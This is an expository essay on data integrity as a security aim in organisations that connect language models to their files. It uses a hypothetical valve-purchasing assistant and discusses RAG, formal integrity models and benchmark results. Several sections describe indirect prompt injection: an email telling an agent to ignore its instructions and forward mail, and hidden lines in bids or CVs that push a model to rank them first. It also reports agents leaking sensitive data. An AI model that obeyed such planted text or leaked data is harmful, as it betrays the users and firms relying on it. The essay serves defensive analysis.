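# Integrity of information as a security property in organisations that build language models into their work

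## What integrity means, and how a language model uses an organisation's documents

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and systems can read a piece of information. Availability means that people can use information and systems when they need them. Integrity means, roughly, that the information is right, or at least that nobody has tampered with it. These meanings differ because information can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it.

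Large language models, programs that produce text in response to text, have made integrity more important. Organisations now connect these models to their own files and let them summarise documents, draft recommendations and sometimes carry them out. A falsehood in a file can then shape a decision even if nobody involved in the decision opened the file. Some security writers conclude that integrity is now the primary concern. Judging that claim requires a definition of integrity and a fairly exact account of how a document comes to affect a decision.

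The usual official definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability come from US law. Congress set them out in the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted them in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). Confidentiality is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", and it is lost when information is disclosed without authorisation. Integrity is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and it is lost when information is modified or destroyed without authorisation. Integrity includes authenticity (a record really comes from its stated author) and non-repudiation (the author cannot later deny having written it). Availability is "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use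 of information", and it is lost when access or use is disrupted.

An office that sells government property loses confidentiality if one bidder obtains inside knowledge about a lot and can price a bid better than the rivals. It loses integrity if someone alters the financial figures for the lot and the office acts on them. It loses availability if nobody can open the call for bids for a day. In Special Publication 800-60, a catalogue that suggests ratings for types of federal information, NIST rates the harm from the altered figures as moderate and the other two harms as low, because actions taken on false financial data can do serious damage. Integrity is not always rated highest. The same catalogue rates all three as low for public relations and legislation tracking, and a worked example in FIPS 199 rates a system for large purchases as moderate on confidentiality and integrity and low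 on availability.

In the catalogue, NIST gives records of user fees a low integrity rating. One reason is that the damage from an altered record depends partly on how quickly somebody uses it, and NIST expects that in most cases nobody will act on it at once. Software that acts on a record seconds after finding it weakens that expectation.

### The narrow and the broad sense

FIPS 199's definition of integrity covers "improper" changes, but its definition of a loss of integrity covers only "unauthorized" ones. If a clerk with authority to edit a file mistypes a price, the change is improper but authorized, so it is unclear whether it counts as a loss of integrity.

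In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of integrity. In the narrow sense, integrity means that nobody tampers with data in storage or in transit, for example by changing a bank balance or deleting an allergy from a medical record. In the broad sense, it means that data is correct from collection through every later use, so inadvertent mistakes also violate it. Schneier argues that a system that cannot guarantee its data is accurate has breached integrity even if no one manipulated anything, just as a website that leaves personal data exposed has breached privacy even if no outsider looked.

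Official definitions of integrity range from narrow to broad. NIST's glossary entry on *integrity* lists more than twenty definitions. Most mean roughly that nobody has altered the data without authority, though one requires preserving the data's original "quality and accuracy". NIST's entry on *data integrity* includes a definition that also covers accidental change and loss. The international standard ISO/IEC 27000:2018, which the storage-industry association SNIA quotes in its dictionary entry on *integrity*, defines the term broadly, as accuracy and completeness. The telecommunications standards body ATIS notes that the word has a narrower meaning in formal security usage.

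Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a 2007 reference for people who write internet standards, divides integrity more finely into data integrity (the values have not changed), source integrity (the source of the values deserves trust) and correctness integrity (the information behind the values is accurate and consistent). For example, a supplier's bid might claim that 95% of its deliveries arrive on time when the true figure is 67%. If the file is exactly what the supplier sent, it has data integrity but lacks correctness integrity, and no checksum or signature will reveal the false claim. Shirey warns that the term "correctness integrity" is neither well known nor precisely defined, which is probably one reason security engineering has concentrated on the part of integrity it can check mechanically.

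Shirey also defines corruption and deception. Corruption is a harmful change to a system's functions or data, and its causes include human error and faulty software as well as tampering. Deception occurs when an authorised reader receives false data and believes it. It affects the reader rather than the record, and that reader can now be a language model.

From here on, "integrity" without a qualifier means, in the broad sense, that information is correct and complete from collection to use, whether the threat is an attacker or a mistake. The narrow sense applies mainly to formal models of who may change what, and to technical protections such as signatures and access rights. A planted document can breach integrity in the broad sense, and also in the narrow sense if the person who planted it had no right to add files. Errors that a language model makes by itself, and errors that a human checker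 misses, breach integrity only in the broad sense.

### An example: the purchasing assistant

In a hypothetical example, a firm buys valves from three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Its purchasing assistant, a language model connected to the firm's files, ranks the suppliers for each contract using a policy file, a supplier scorecard, the bids and the purchasing department's emails. The purchasing manager edits the policy, clerks update the scorecard from delivery records, the suppliers write the bids, and anyone who has the department's address can send it an email.

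Under the current policy, price counts for 50% of a supplier's score, on-time delivery for 30% and quality for 20%. The price score comes from the bid and the other two from the scorecard. With correct data the result is:

| Supplier | Price | Delivery | Quality | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70 | 95 | 90 | 81.5 |
| Birch | 90 | 67 | 72 | 79.5 |
| Cedar | 80 | 75 | 75 | 77.5 |

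Alder should win by two points. The assistant writes a short memo with its ranking and reasons, a buyer approves it, and the assistant emails the winner and saves the memo in the firm's files.

### From stored file to decision

The assistant searches a document store, which holds the organisation's files, wiki pages, emails and records. Software typically splits each document into passages and builds an index over them. Sparse indexes match words, while dense indexes represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers and find the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. Splitting can cause problems even when every file is correct, because a rule can end up in one passage and its exception in the next.

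When the buyer asks for a ranking, a search comes first and the model's answer second. This arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Igbekele and Daramola (2026), in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, describe it as two components, a retriever that finds material and a generator that writes the answer. Its appeal is that the model can use current information without retraining. The original version, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), has a compact mathematical form. For a question $x$, candidate passages $z$ and an answer $y$ made of pieces $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, one of its two variants computes

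$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}K} p_\eta(z|x) \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

The first factor is the weight the retriever gives a passage $z$ for the question. The product is the probability that the generator writes this answer, piece by piece, given that passage. The sum runs over the $K$ passages with the highest weights. No term measures whether $z$ is true. Training pushes the retriever towards passages that led to right answers, so it learns something about usefulness, but a newly added file gets its weight from how well it matches the question.

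Many systems use a simpler form, which Igbekele and Daramola list as retrieve-then-generate: the software fetches the best passages and places them all in the model's input. The full input the model receives to produce an answer is called the context. In the purchasing case, it holds the developer's standing instructions, the buyer's request, two paragraphs of policy, some scorecard rows and parts of three bids. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that each message has a role, such as "user" or "tool", but the software joins the messages into one string of text before feeding it to the model. The manager's policy and a stranger's email therefore reach the model in the same string.

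The model composes its answer from this string. It may summarise the bids, compare them, do the arithmetic and give reasons, and it can make mistakes at any of these steps even when the inputs are perfect. Costa and colleagues point out that models err even when all the data is trustworthy, for instance by misreading what the user wants or requesting an unnecessary action.

Unlike an assistant that only answers questions, an agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file search, an editor or an email program. Costa and colleagues describe the usual loop. The software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with either text or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back, until the model gives a final answer. A false figure that enters the conversation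 in the second round is therefore still there in the tenth. Agents can also choose what to search for, and designers often chain several model calls so that each works on the output of the one before.

When the agent finishes, it saves its memo in the document store, where the next search can find it beside the policy and the scorecard. Many agents also keep a memory. A language model by itself retains nothing from one task to the next, so the surrounding software stores notes the agent writes ("Birch is cheap but often late") and puts the relevant ones back into the context later. Agent memory is in effect a small document store written mainly by the agent.

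### Indirect prompt injection

A document can command a language model as well as misinform it, because instructions and reference material reach the model as one text. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model will read, so that it follows them as if they came from its user. It is called "indirect" to distinguish it from typing manipulative instructions straight into the chat. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an employee asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains a line telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model complies, an integrity failure causes a loss of confidentiality, so the three aims are not independent.

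Companies bidding for a contract have an obvious motive to manipulate a language model that summarises the bids. Computer Weekly's *How AI can attack corporate decision-making* reports a 2025 demonstration in London by Matthew Sutton, a solution architect at Advai. Sutton described how bidders who know that a model will summarise the submissions could hide instructions in their own bid, telling the model to present it more favourably than rival bids or to ignore the rivals altogether. Sutton thinks this doesn't take much programming skill, so more people could influence a tender.

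Schneier classifies prompt injection as an integrity violation and attributes it to the model's inability to tell legitimate data from malicious commands. Planting false information is a different kind of attack because it needs no command. A model that ignored every instruction embedded in a bid could still be misled by a lie about delivery times.

Trusted and untrusted sources are also harder to tell apart inside a firm than they seem. Costa and colleagues give a corporate database search as an example of a tool that returns trusted information, and a public web search as one that returns untrusted information. The purchasing assistant's store is internal, but outsiders wrote the bids and much of the email in it.

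### Where a falsehood can enter

The table follows the purchasing assistant from file to decision. Its last column applies the narrow sense of integrity.

| Point on the path | Example | Unauthorised change to a file? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | Someone with a stolen login edits the policy weights | Yes |
| Storing | A clerk swaps two digits and enters Birch's delivery score as 76 | No, the clerk may edit the scorecard |
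| Storing | Birch exaggerates its record in its bid | No, the file is what Birch sent |
| Searching | The search returns last year's policy | No, both versions are intact |
| Filling the context | Birch's bid brings in a hidden instruction to rank it first | No, Birch may submit a bid |
| Reasoning | The model drops a condition while summarising | No |
| Acting | The agent emails the award to the wrong supplier | No |
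| Saving | A mistaken memo joins the firm's records | No, the assistant may write there |

Only the stolen login is a clear breach in the narrow sense. Access rights can stop some of the others as a side effect, for example by keeping bids out of the folder that holds the policy, but a control that checks only whether a change was authorised allows seven of the eight.

Small errors can change the outcome. With 76 in place of 67, Birch's score rises from 79.5 to 82.2 and it beats Alder. Using the outdated policy changes the ranking even more. If last year's weights were 70% for price, 20% for delivery and 10% for quality, Birch scores 83.6, Cedar 78.5 and Alder 77.0. Alder, which should have won, comes last even though every number in every file is accurate. The buyer who approves the memo could catch either error by opening the sources. Sutton thinks people should question the references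 that accompany a model's answer, but that checking them every time would be unrealistic and would defeat the purpose of having the model.

Saving the result makes the error harder to remove. Suppose nobody catches the clerk's mistyped number, and the memo records that Birch ranked first with an acceptable delivery record. Next quarter somebody asks which valve supplier is reliable, and the search returns the memo, possibly with a note in the agent's memory that agrees with it. The two look like separate confirmations, but both come from the same mistyped number. If the clerk then corrects the scorecard, the memo and the note will still contain the error.

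## The argument for putting integrity first, and its critics

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Davi Ottenheimer, who works on trust and digital ethics, argue for putting integrity first in two 2025 essays. In *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, they grant that confidentiality, integrity and availability matter "to different degrees in different contexts", but hold that integrity will matter most in a world full of AI systems and agents. In *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, they call it the core organising principle of AI security. Writing alone, Schneier says integrity is the biggest security problem for anyone building an AI system.

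Their case begins with a short history. In the 1990s organisations rushed to put material online, and availability was the priority. When shops and social networks began gathering personal data, confidentiality became the priority. They expect integrity to take over in the next web, where software agents will act for people. Schneier and Barath Raghavan add in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) that engineers learned to cope with lost availability by replicating systems and with breaches of confidentiality by encrypting data, but have not yet found an equivalent for integrity. The case for putting integrity first therefore rests partly on its being the most neglected property, which is a weaker claim than that its failures are the most harmful.

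Predictions of a shift towards attacks on integrity are older than AI agents. In 2015 the US Director of National Intelligence expected more operations that alter data instead of deleting it, and Just Security (2015) quotes the warning that officials, executives and investors decide badly when they cannot trust their information. Schneier predicted a similar shift in *Integrity and Availability Threats* (2016), but he was thinking of connected cars, door locks and medical devices. The US threat assessment he quoted in *The 2016 National Threat Assessment* already named AI as something that would make such manipulation worse. The prediction has lasted a decade while its main cause changed, which is grounds for some suspicion, though it may just have been early. Both men also hold posts at Inrupt, a company that works on Solid, the system of personal data stores their essays recommend, which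 is a reason for caution about their remedy more than their diagnosis.

Proponents of putting integrity first also want an adjective for it. Confidentiality has "confidential" and availability has "available", but integrity has no adjective in common use. Schneier proposes "integrous", which the *Oxford English Dictionary* records from the mid-1600s and now marks as obsolete. A reader of the reposted essay on Schneier on Security, *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025), suggested "intact" instead. However, "intact" fits only the narrow sense of integrity, since Birch's bid is intact even though it is exaggerated.

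Ottenheimer and Schneier divide integrity into four kinds, which cover a lot of ground:

- Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of what enters a system. They cite the Facebook outage of 2021, which began with one mistaken command.
- Processing integrity means that a system turns inputs into outputs correctly. In the 2003 blackout in the US and Canada, a control-room process failed to refresh.
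- Storage integrity means that information stays correct while systems keep or transmit it. In 2023 a corrupted database file stopped all departing flights in the US.
- Contextual integrity means that information flows only where the norms of its setting allow. A smart speaker that turns family talk into advertising profiles violates it.

The last of these is a privacy concept, and its inclusion matters later, when the dispute depends on which aim an incident violates.

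The essays assert more than they demonstrate and never lay out their premises in order. Pieced together, the premises are that a model cannot reliably tell data from commands; that one record feeds many decisions; that the people who used to read the sources, and might have noticed something odd, no longer do; that a wrong answer looks like a right one, so nobody raises an alarm; and that the system saves its answers and reads them again.

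### Data and commands

The claim about commands has the best support. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which parts are instructions. David C gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate could hide a line in their CV telling the tool to approve it for interview.

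Schneier and Raghavan doubt that any patch for prompt injection will keep working, because attackers can copy the markers that developers put around untrusted text and claim the authority that developers give to higher-ranked instructions. David C reports that marking external text and similar techniques make attacks harder, but he thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix like the one for SQL injection.

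Schneier's claim that the model "can't distinguish" data from commands is a little too strong. If models followed every stray instruction in the text they process, nobody could use them to summarise email. But the argument for putting integrity first only requires that models sometimes follow such instructions, because an attacker can keep adjusting the text until one does.

The point about commands covers only part of the problem. A model that never followed instructions in a retrieved document could still rely on a false delivery figure in one. Confusing data with commands gives attackers a new method, but it does not explain why ordinary false data should have become more dangerous. The argument depends on its other claims for that.

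### One record, many decisions, fewer readers

Schneier and Ottenheimer warn that failures can cascade through connected systems and amplify errors. Shared records have always carried this risk, since a wrong price list makes every order that uses it wrong. Semantic search extends their reach because it can bring a supplier scorecard into a draft budget or a reply to a complaint, even though the people who maintain it never anticipated those uses or checked it for them.

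Sharing also has advantages that the essays omit. A shared scorecard lets the firm correct a mistake in one place, and each decision that uses the scorecard gives somebody another chance to spot one. Five buyers with private spreadsheets would each make their own errors, and probably nobody would compare the spreadsheets. One bad record does more damage in a connected firm, but it is less clear that the firm's errors do more damage in total.

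Ottenheimer and Schneier write that people sometimes detect lapses in integrity, while autonomous systems may miss the warning signs and make the breach far worse. They give no measurements. For a firm that now uses a model to score bids, the test is whether buyers who read the bids noticed something odd more often than the firm does now. A buyer with many contracts to award may never have read much, and a model can compare every score with the delivery records. Experiments are needed to find out whether the firm misses more problems without the readers than it catches through the model's checks.

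People who read the files can supply knowledge that isn't in them, which cross-checking between files cannot do. The buyer may remember that Birch's last two deliveries were late. Just Security describes the case of the Stuxnet worm, which reported normal operation to an Iranian control room while the plant's centrifuges were failing. According to accounts that reached the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. This works when there is something to look at, but Just Security adds that it would work much less well for bank accounts. The purchasing firm is somewhere in between, because it can count the valves Birch delivers late but can't observe that Alder would have delivered them on time.

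### Wrong answers that look right

A memo based on the mistyped score reads exactly like a memo based on the correct one. Schneier and Ottenheimer describe outputs that are "subtly flawed" but look valid on the surface. Schneier and Raghavan similarly argue that injected instructions exploit the model's normal behaviour of following instructions in ordinary language, so monitoring software has no malfunction to detect. Integrity failures in older systems can also go unnoticed for a long time. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the essays' examples, Russian hackers inserted malicious code into a software product that went out to 18,000 customers, and nobody detected it for 14 months.

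But breaches of confidentiality can go unnoticed too. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the owner may learn of the theft only when the contents turn up somewhere. Some integrity failures, on the other hand, are noticed quickly. If the assistant orders valves of the wrong diameter, the first fitter to open the box will complain. The errors that stay hidden are those that produce results within the range people expect. An attacker can aim for that range, while a typing mistake falls within it only by chance.

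Saved outputs then prolong the error. Schneier and Raghavan describe an agent whose conversation contains a hidden instruction. If the agent summarises the conversation, the instruction passes into the summary. If its operators clear the history, they lose everything else the agent had learned, and if they keep the history, the instruction remains. Paper records had a similar problem when one report quoted another and nobody checked the original, but agents repeat errors faster, and often without any person deciding that a note should be kept. The damage seems to depend a good deal on design. A firm that stored the source of every figure beside each memo could at least find the memos affected by a corrected scorecard.

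### How the harm adds up

A small formula shows how these claims combine. Let $d$ be the number of decisions a day, $s$ the share that relies on the false record, $t$ the number of days until somebody discovers it, and $c$ the average cost of each wrong decision. Then

$$\text{harm} = d \times s \times t \times c$$

Suppose a firm makes 40 decisions a day, 5% of them rely on the record, the error in it takes 60 days to discover, and each wrong decision costs $500. Two decisions a day go wrong, 120 in all, and the harm is 40 × 0.05 × 60 × 500 = $60,000. All the inputs are invented, so the example is informative only about how the harm changes with them.

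| Change to the example | Harm |
|---|---|
| None | $60,000 |
| Somebody finds the error after 5 days | $5,000 |
| The firm automates more and makes 400 decisions a day | $600,000 |
| The error changes the outcome in only one of four decisions that rely on it | $15,000 |
| After the correction, old memos spoil one more decision every two days for 120 days | $90,000 |

An error probably changes only some of the decisions that rely on it. In the valve contract, a delivery score of 76 instead of 67 put Birch ahead of Alder, by 82.2 to 81.5. If Alder's price score had been 73 instead of 70, Alder would have scored 83.0 and won despite the error. Because many errors make no difference to the decision, a formula that counts every reliant decision as wrong overstates the damage.

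The formula also treats discovery time as independent of the other quantities, which it probably isn't. A record that spoils 20 decisions a day gives people many more chances to notice the error than one that spoils two a month. Large errors in busy records should therefore be found sooner, which limits the harm somewhat. The exception is an error that nobody experiences as an error, such as the steady rejection of a good supplier.

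An outage is different. If the purchasing assistant is down for a day, 40 decisions wait. If each delay costs $100, the firm loses $4,000, but everybody knows about the problem by mid-morning and buyers can telephone the suppliers. Outages can still do serious harm. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals. But people can start responding to an outage at once, and the damage mostly stops growing when the service returns.

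A leak doesn't fit the formula either. Its cost depends on who obtains the information and what they do with it, and hardly at all on how many decisions the firm makes. The firm also can't take the information back. Schneier's earlier essay *Real-World Security and the Internet of Things* cites a survey that put the average cost of a data breach at $3.8 million. At $1,000 a day, the false record in the example would take more than ten years to do as much damage. The comparison is rough, because a survey of breaches leaves out the many leaks that cost nobody anything, and a firm has more than one false record. The calculation shows only that harm from a false record grows with automation and time. It doesn't show that integrity failures cost more than leaks, and the essays include no figures that would.

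### The case for confidentiality first

Alfredo Metere, a consultant, puts confidentiality ahead of integrity in *enclawed* (2026). The paper describes a hardened version of OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a personal AI assistant to chat services and model providers. Metere built it for organisations such as banks, hospitals and defence contractors, and based its access control on a formal secrecy model, mainly because Metere considers the main risk in these settings to be unauthorised disclosure, "not modification or fraud". A matching integrity model, Biba's, was left to future work. Metere holds that integrity and availability matter, but only after an organisation has secured confidentiality, because the legal rules on patient data, inside information in finance and sensitive government information are primarily confidentiality rules.

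This shows what a designer for regulated sectors will be asked to deliver. It is weaker evidence about harm, because Metere doesn't measure harm and chooses sectors where the law already puts secrecy first. In a hospital, deleting an allergy from a patient's record can kill the patient, while leaking it rarely does. The software itself also relies heavily on integrity in the narrow sense. It requires modules to be signed, keeps an audit log in which any alteration shows, and can undo an agent's actions. Metere's design protects the integrity of the software but leaves open whether the documents it processes are true.

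*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, offers the critics better evidence by testing how office agents leak information in ordinary work. It contains 125 workplace scenarios in which an agent has to look up information and pass it on. The scenarios cover five directions of communication: up to a superior, down to staff, across to a peer, diagonally across the organisation, and out to an external party. Each normally includes four pieces of information that the recipient needs and four sensitive ones that the recipient should not get. A language model simulates the email, chat and calendar tools, which return both kinds of information mixed together. A language model also judges which items appear in the agent's final message.

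Fu and colleagues report three rates. The violation rate is the share of cases in which at least one sensitive item leaked, the leakage rate is the share of sensitive items that leaked, and the conveyance rate is the share of essential items that reached the recipient. Across nine models, the violation rate ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, and the leakage rate from 6.1% to 26.7%. Agents leaked more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to people inside the company. The agents passed on too much information even though nobody attacked them and none of the files were false.

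More useful agents tended to leak more. Conveyance, the share of essential items an agent delivered, had a correlation of about 0.4 with both leakage and violations. DeepSeek-R1, the best at withholding sensitive information, delivered only 53% of the essential items. Among the three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models conveyed more and leaked more, perhaps because small models overlook sensitive details in long documents. When a user pressed GPT-5 to be thorough and listed sources for it to consult, its violation rate nearly doubled and it delivered fewer of the essential items. A plain instruction to withhold sensitive information cut GPT-5's violations from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also cut conveyance from 93% to 81%.

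That last trade-off matters for both sides. A report missing a fifth of what its reader needed is incomplete, so the more discreet agent has damaged integrity, in the broad sense, to protect confidentiality. An organisation can't assume that pursuing one aim will secure the other.

The benchmark's scenarios are synthetic, and its judging model agreed with human raters in 83% to 91% of cases, so some of the smaller differences may be errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. No comparable experiment gives the same agents false records and compares the harm from both kinds of failure, so the results show that leaking is common but not that it is worse than acting on false information. They are still evidence against the idea that engineers have largely dealt with confidentiality and can now move on. A reader of Schneier on Security made the same complaint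 from experience, saying that data theft has gone on for years with little penalty for the careless and asking why anyone would handle integrity better.

Executives appear to share the critics' priorities. In the World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity*, part of its outlook for 2026, 34% named data leaks as their leading concern about generative AI, up from 22% the year before, while concern about attackers' growing capabilities fell from 47% to 29%. These figures only measure worry, and a leak is easier to worry about than a wrong score that nobody has found.

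### If every error is a breach

Another objection is that the broad definition of an integrity breach covers too much. It includes any failure to guarantee accuracy, which Schneier likens to leaving personal data exposed on a website. But a website can be free of exposed personal data, whereas no sizeable organisation can guarantee that all its records are accurate. Every such organisation would therefore always be in breach, and the term would not help a security team decide what to work on first.

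The list of integrity failures that accompanies Ottenheimer and Schneier's essay shows how broadly the term can be applied. It includes the Ariane 5 rocket lost to a number too large for its format, the Mars orbiter lost to a mix-up of units, and an image generator that kept drawing chief executives as white men. Most people would call these engineering faults or bias. If they are all security failures, then integrity comes first almost by definition, because the term covers most of what can go wrong with a computer.

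There is a reasonable case for the broad sense of integrity, which covers mistakes as well as tampering. A purchasing manager who finds a wrong delivery score does not know at first whether a clerk slipped or Birch's salesman got hold of a login, and the order goes to the wrong firm in either case. The same habits, such as keeping the original delivery records and comparing them with the scorecard, catch both. The broad sense is therefore useful for adding up damage and designing checks, while the narrow sense is better for deciding whether to call the police. The argument goes wrong when someone uses the broad sense to show how large the problem is and then proposes signatures and access controls, which mostly address the narrow one. Schneier and Ottenheimer sometimes come close to this, since cryptographic verification is central to their remedy, although they also ask for data that is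 accurate when collected.

Critics can add that organisations have always had false information in their files. One commenter on the reposted essay pointed to a bank that merged the records of twin sisters, possibly without AI. Another, an automation engineer in the pharmaceutical industry for 20 years, said the industry has long tested and validated any software that could affect a patient. If a clerk used to copy the scorecard into a ranking without looking at the delivery records, and a model now does the same, integrity is no worse than before.

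This seems right as far as it goes, and it usefully narrows the claim. Language models can increase the quantities in the formula: the number of decisions a day, the share that relies on any given file, and perhaps the time until discovery. Whether they do so in a particular firm is an empirical question. The only difference in kind is that a model may follow instructions contained in a document it reads.

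Sectors differ too, and Schneier and Ottenheimer concede that the aims matter to different degrees in different contexts. The worst event is probably a leak for a law firm working on a secret merger, a wrong dose for a hospital pharmacy, and calls that don't get through for an emergency call centre. Needs also vary within an organisation. In the purchasing department, the rival bids need secrecy until the deadline, the scorecard needs to be right, and last year's policy needs little of either. It makes more sense to rank the aims for each kind of file and each use than for a whole organisation.

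### Cause or damage

Part of the disagreement is about how to classify incidents. In the earlier example, an email makes an agent forward a private message. Integrity fails when the stranger's text replaces the user's instructions, and confidentiality fails a moment later when the agent sends the message. The incident is an integrity failure if classified by cause and a confidentiality failure if classified by damage. Both classifications are correct, but they will produce different totals.

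Ottenheimer and Schneier mostly classify incidents by cause. Their list of integrity failures includes the 2023 ChatGPT bug that showed users other people's conversation histories, which almost anyone would call a leak, and the CrowdStrike crash, which almost anyone would call an outage. The category widens further if it includes contextual integrity, a concept from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Fu and colleagues use the concept to measure privacy failures, but Schneier, in a post of August 2026, treats it as part of the integrity problem. He cites *CIMemories*, a benchmark in which models with memory disclosed up to 69% of a user's personal details where they should not have. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Leaks therefore accumulate through memory much as errors do, and the same finding can support putting either integrity or confidentiality first.

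A loss of confidentiality can also lead to a loss of integrity. If the salesman at Birch gets hold of a clerk's password, he can use it to alter the scorecard.

The choice of ledger affects where an organisation puts its protections. David C passes on a rule from a public discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model handles text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule the purchasing assistant could not send email while it was reading Birch's bid, so a hidden order to forward the mailbox would fail. A hidden order to rank Birch first would still work, because the buyer asked the assistant to rank the bids.

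## Formal models of integrity

The privilege rule that David C passes on is about fifty years old in substance. Kenneth Biba worked out a precise version for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), with a focus on computers shared by many users. Under Biba's rules, software decides which files a program may read or change based on how far the files' sources deserve trust. Because the software never has to judge a file's content, a computer can enforce the rules reliably, but the rules can't separate a true file from a false one.

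### Biba's rules

Military computers already attached secrecy levels to files, but Biba gave the example of a database of interstate transport routes that these levels could not protect. Many routine programs need to read it, so it can't be secret, but logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. Biba therefore gave every file and every running program an integrity level separate from its secrecy level. A file's integrity level depends on how much damage sabotaging it could do.

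The strict form of the policy has three rules:

- No reading down: a program may read only files at its own level or above.
- No writing up: a program may change only files at its own level or below.
- No calling up: a program may ask only programs at its own level or below to act for it.

A program $s$ may read a file $o$ only if $il(s) \le il(o)$, and may change it only if $il(o) \le il(s)$, where $il(x)$ is the integrity level of $x$.

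The ban on writing up stops direct sabotage. The ban on reading down stops the indirect kind, which Biba compares to poison slipped into food. Together they guarantee that no chain of reading and writing, however long, carries information from a less trusted file to a more trusted one. Suppose one assistant reads Birch's bid and writes a memo, and another assistant reads the memo and edits the supplier scorecard. Each step that the rules allow adds one inequality:

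$$il(\text{scorecard}) \le il(\text{assistant 2}) \le il(\text{memo}) \le il(\text{assistant 1}) \le il(\text{bid})$$

The firm could not rate the scorecard as more trusted than the bid, because at least one of the four steps would then break a rule and the software would refuse that step.

Strict integrity puts many files out of reach. A trusted purchasing assistant could not open a bid at all. Biba's low-water-mark policy lets the assistant open the bid, but its level then drops to the level of what it has read:

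$$il'(s) = \min\{il(s),\, il(o)\}$$

Here $il'(s)$ is the program's level after reading, which can fall but never rise. The guarantee about chains still holds, because the program can no longer change anything above its new level. Biba complained that the policy shows "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program can lose access to the files it needs to finish its job, and the only remedy is to restart it. A user can easily restart an assistant by opening a new conversation, but the assistant loses whatever it had found out.

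Biba also described looser variants. One lets a program read anything and only forbids writing up, so the program itself must check what it reads. An ordinary office assistant built on a language model, with wide reading rights and limited writing rights, works in much the same way, but nobody can verify that the model does the checking. Another variant allows every change but lowers the level of the changed file, which makes corruption visible but does not prevent it. Biba thought this a poor fit for a computer system because careless use would reduce everything to the lowest level.

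Ordinary computers have used parts of the scheme. Windows Vista, for example, ran Internet Explorer at a low integrity level by default, so that an attacker who took over the browser still couldn't change system files.

The guarantees depend on the levels being assigned properly. Biba suggested basing a person's level on their secrecy clearance, reasoning that someone trusted not to leak information is unlikely to sabotage it. This is plausible for malice but does not apply to typing errors. Biba was mainly concerned with deliberate attacks and left faulty programs to program verification.

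### Clark and Wilson's rules for records

Businesses worry about fraud and error by people authorised to change their accounts, and trust levels do little to prevent either. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a model drawn from accounting. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, on a meeting held that October, Clark and Wilson suggested that work on data security had favoured the confidentiality that the defence establishment wanted over the integrity that commerce required.

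In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change important records only through approved procedures, called well-formed transactions, which take the records from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, the classic example, a bookkeeper enters each payment both as money going out and as the thing it bought, so an error in either entry puts the books out of balance. The model also requires separation of duties, which means that different people carry out the steps of a job. One employee authorises an order, another records the arrival of the goods and another approves the payment, so an employee would need accomplices to steal. Verification procedures check that the records are valid, and a log of every change lets an auditor reconstruct what happened.

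Under these rules a clerk would enter a delivery note instead of typing a delivery score into the supplier scorecard. An approved procedure would match the note to the order and recalculate the score from all of Birch's deliveries, so a clerk could not mistype the score as 76. A clerk could still enter a wrong date on a delivery note, but a verification procedure that compares the notes with the warehouse's receipts might find it. Biba's rules provide no way to detect the mistyped 76, because a trusted clerk entered it in a trusted file.

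Clark and Wilson also cover data from outside, such as bids. A procedure that takes in unverified data must either convert it into a valid record or reject it.

The integrity model requires somebody to certify each procedure. That is feasible for a short program that recalculates a score, but it is hard to see how anyone could certify a language model, which may keep a condition when it summarises one bid and drop it in the next. A firm could still let the language model draft a change and have a small certified procedure check and enter it. Separation of duties is also a concern if one copy of a language model ranks the bids and another approves the ranking, because a sentence that misled one would probably mislead the other.

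### How labels combine

Later work on information flow turned Biba's levels into labels that software attaches to data and combines as the data moves. Costa and colleagues apply this to agents. In the simplest case there are two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and an operation written ⊔, the "join", which gives the label of anything made from two ingredients:

$$T \sqcup T = T \qquad T \sqcup U = U \qquad U \sqcup U = U$$

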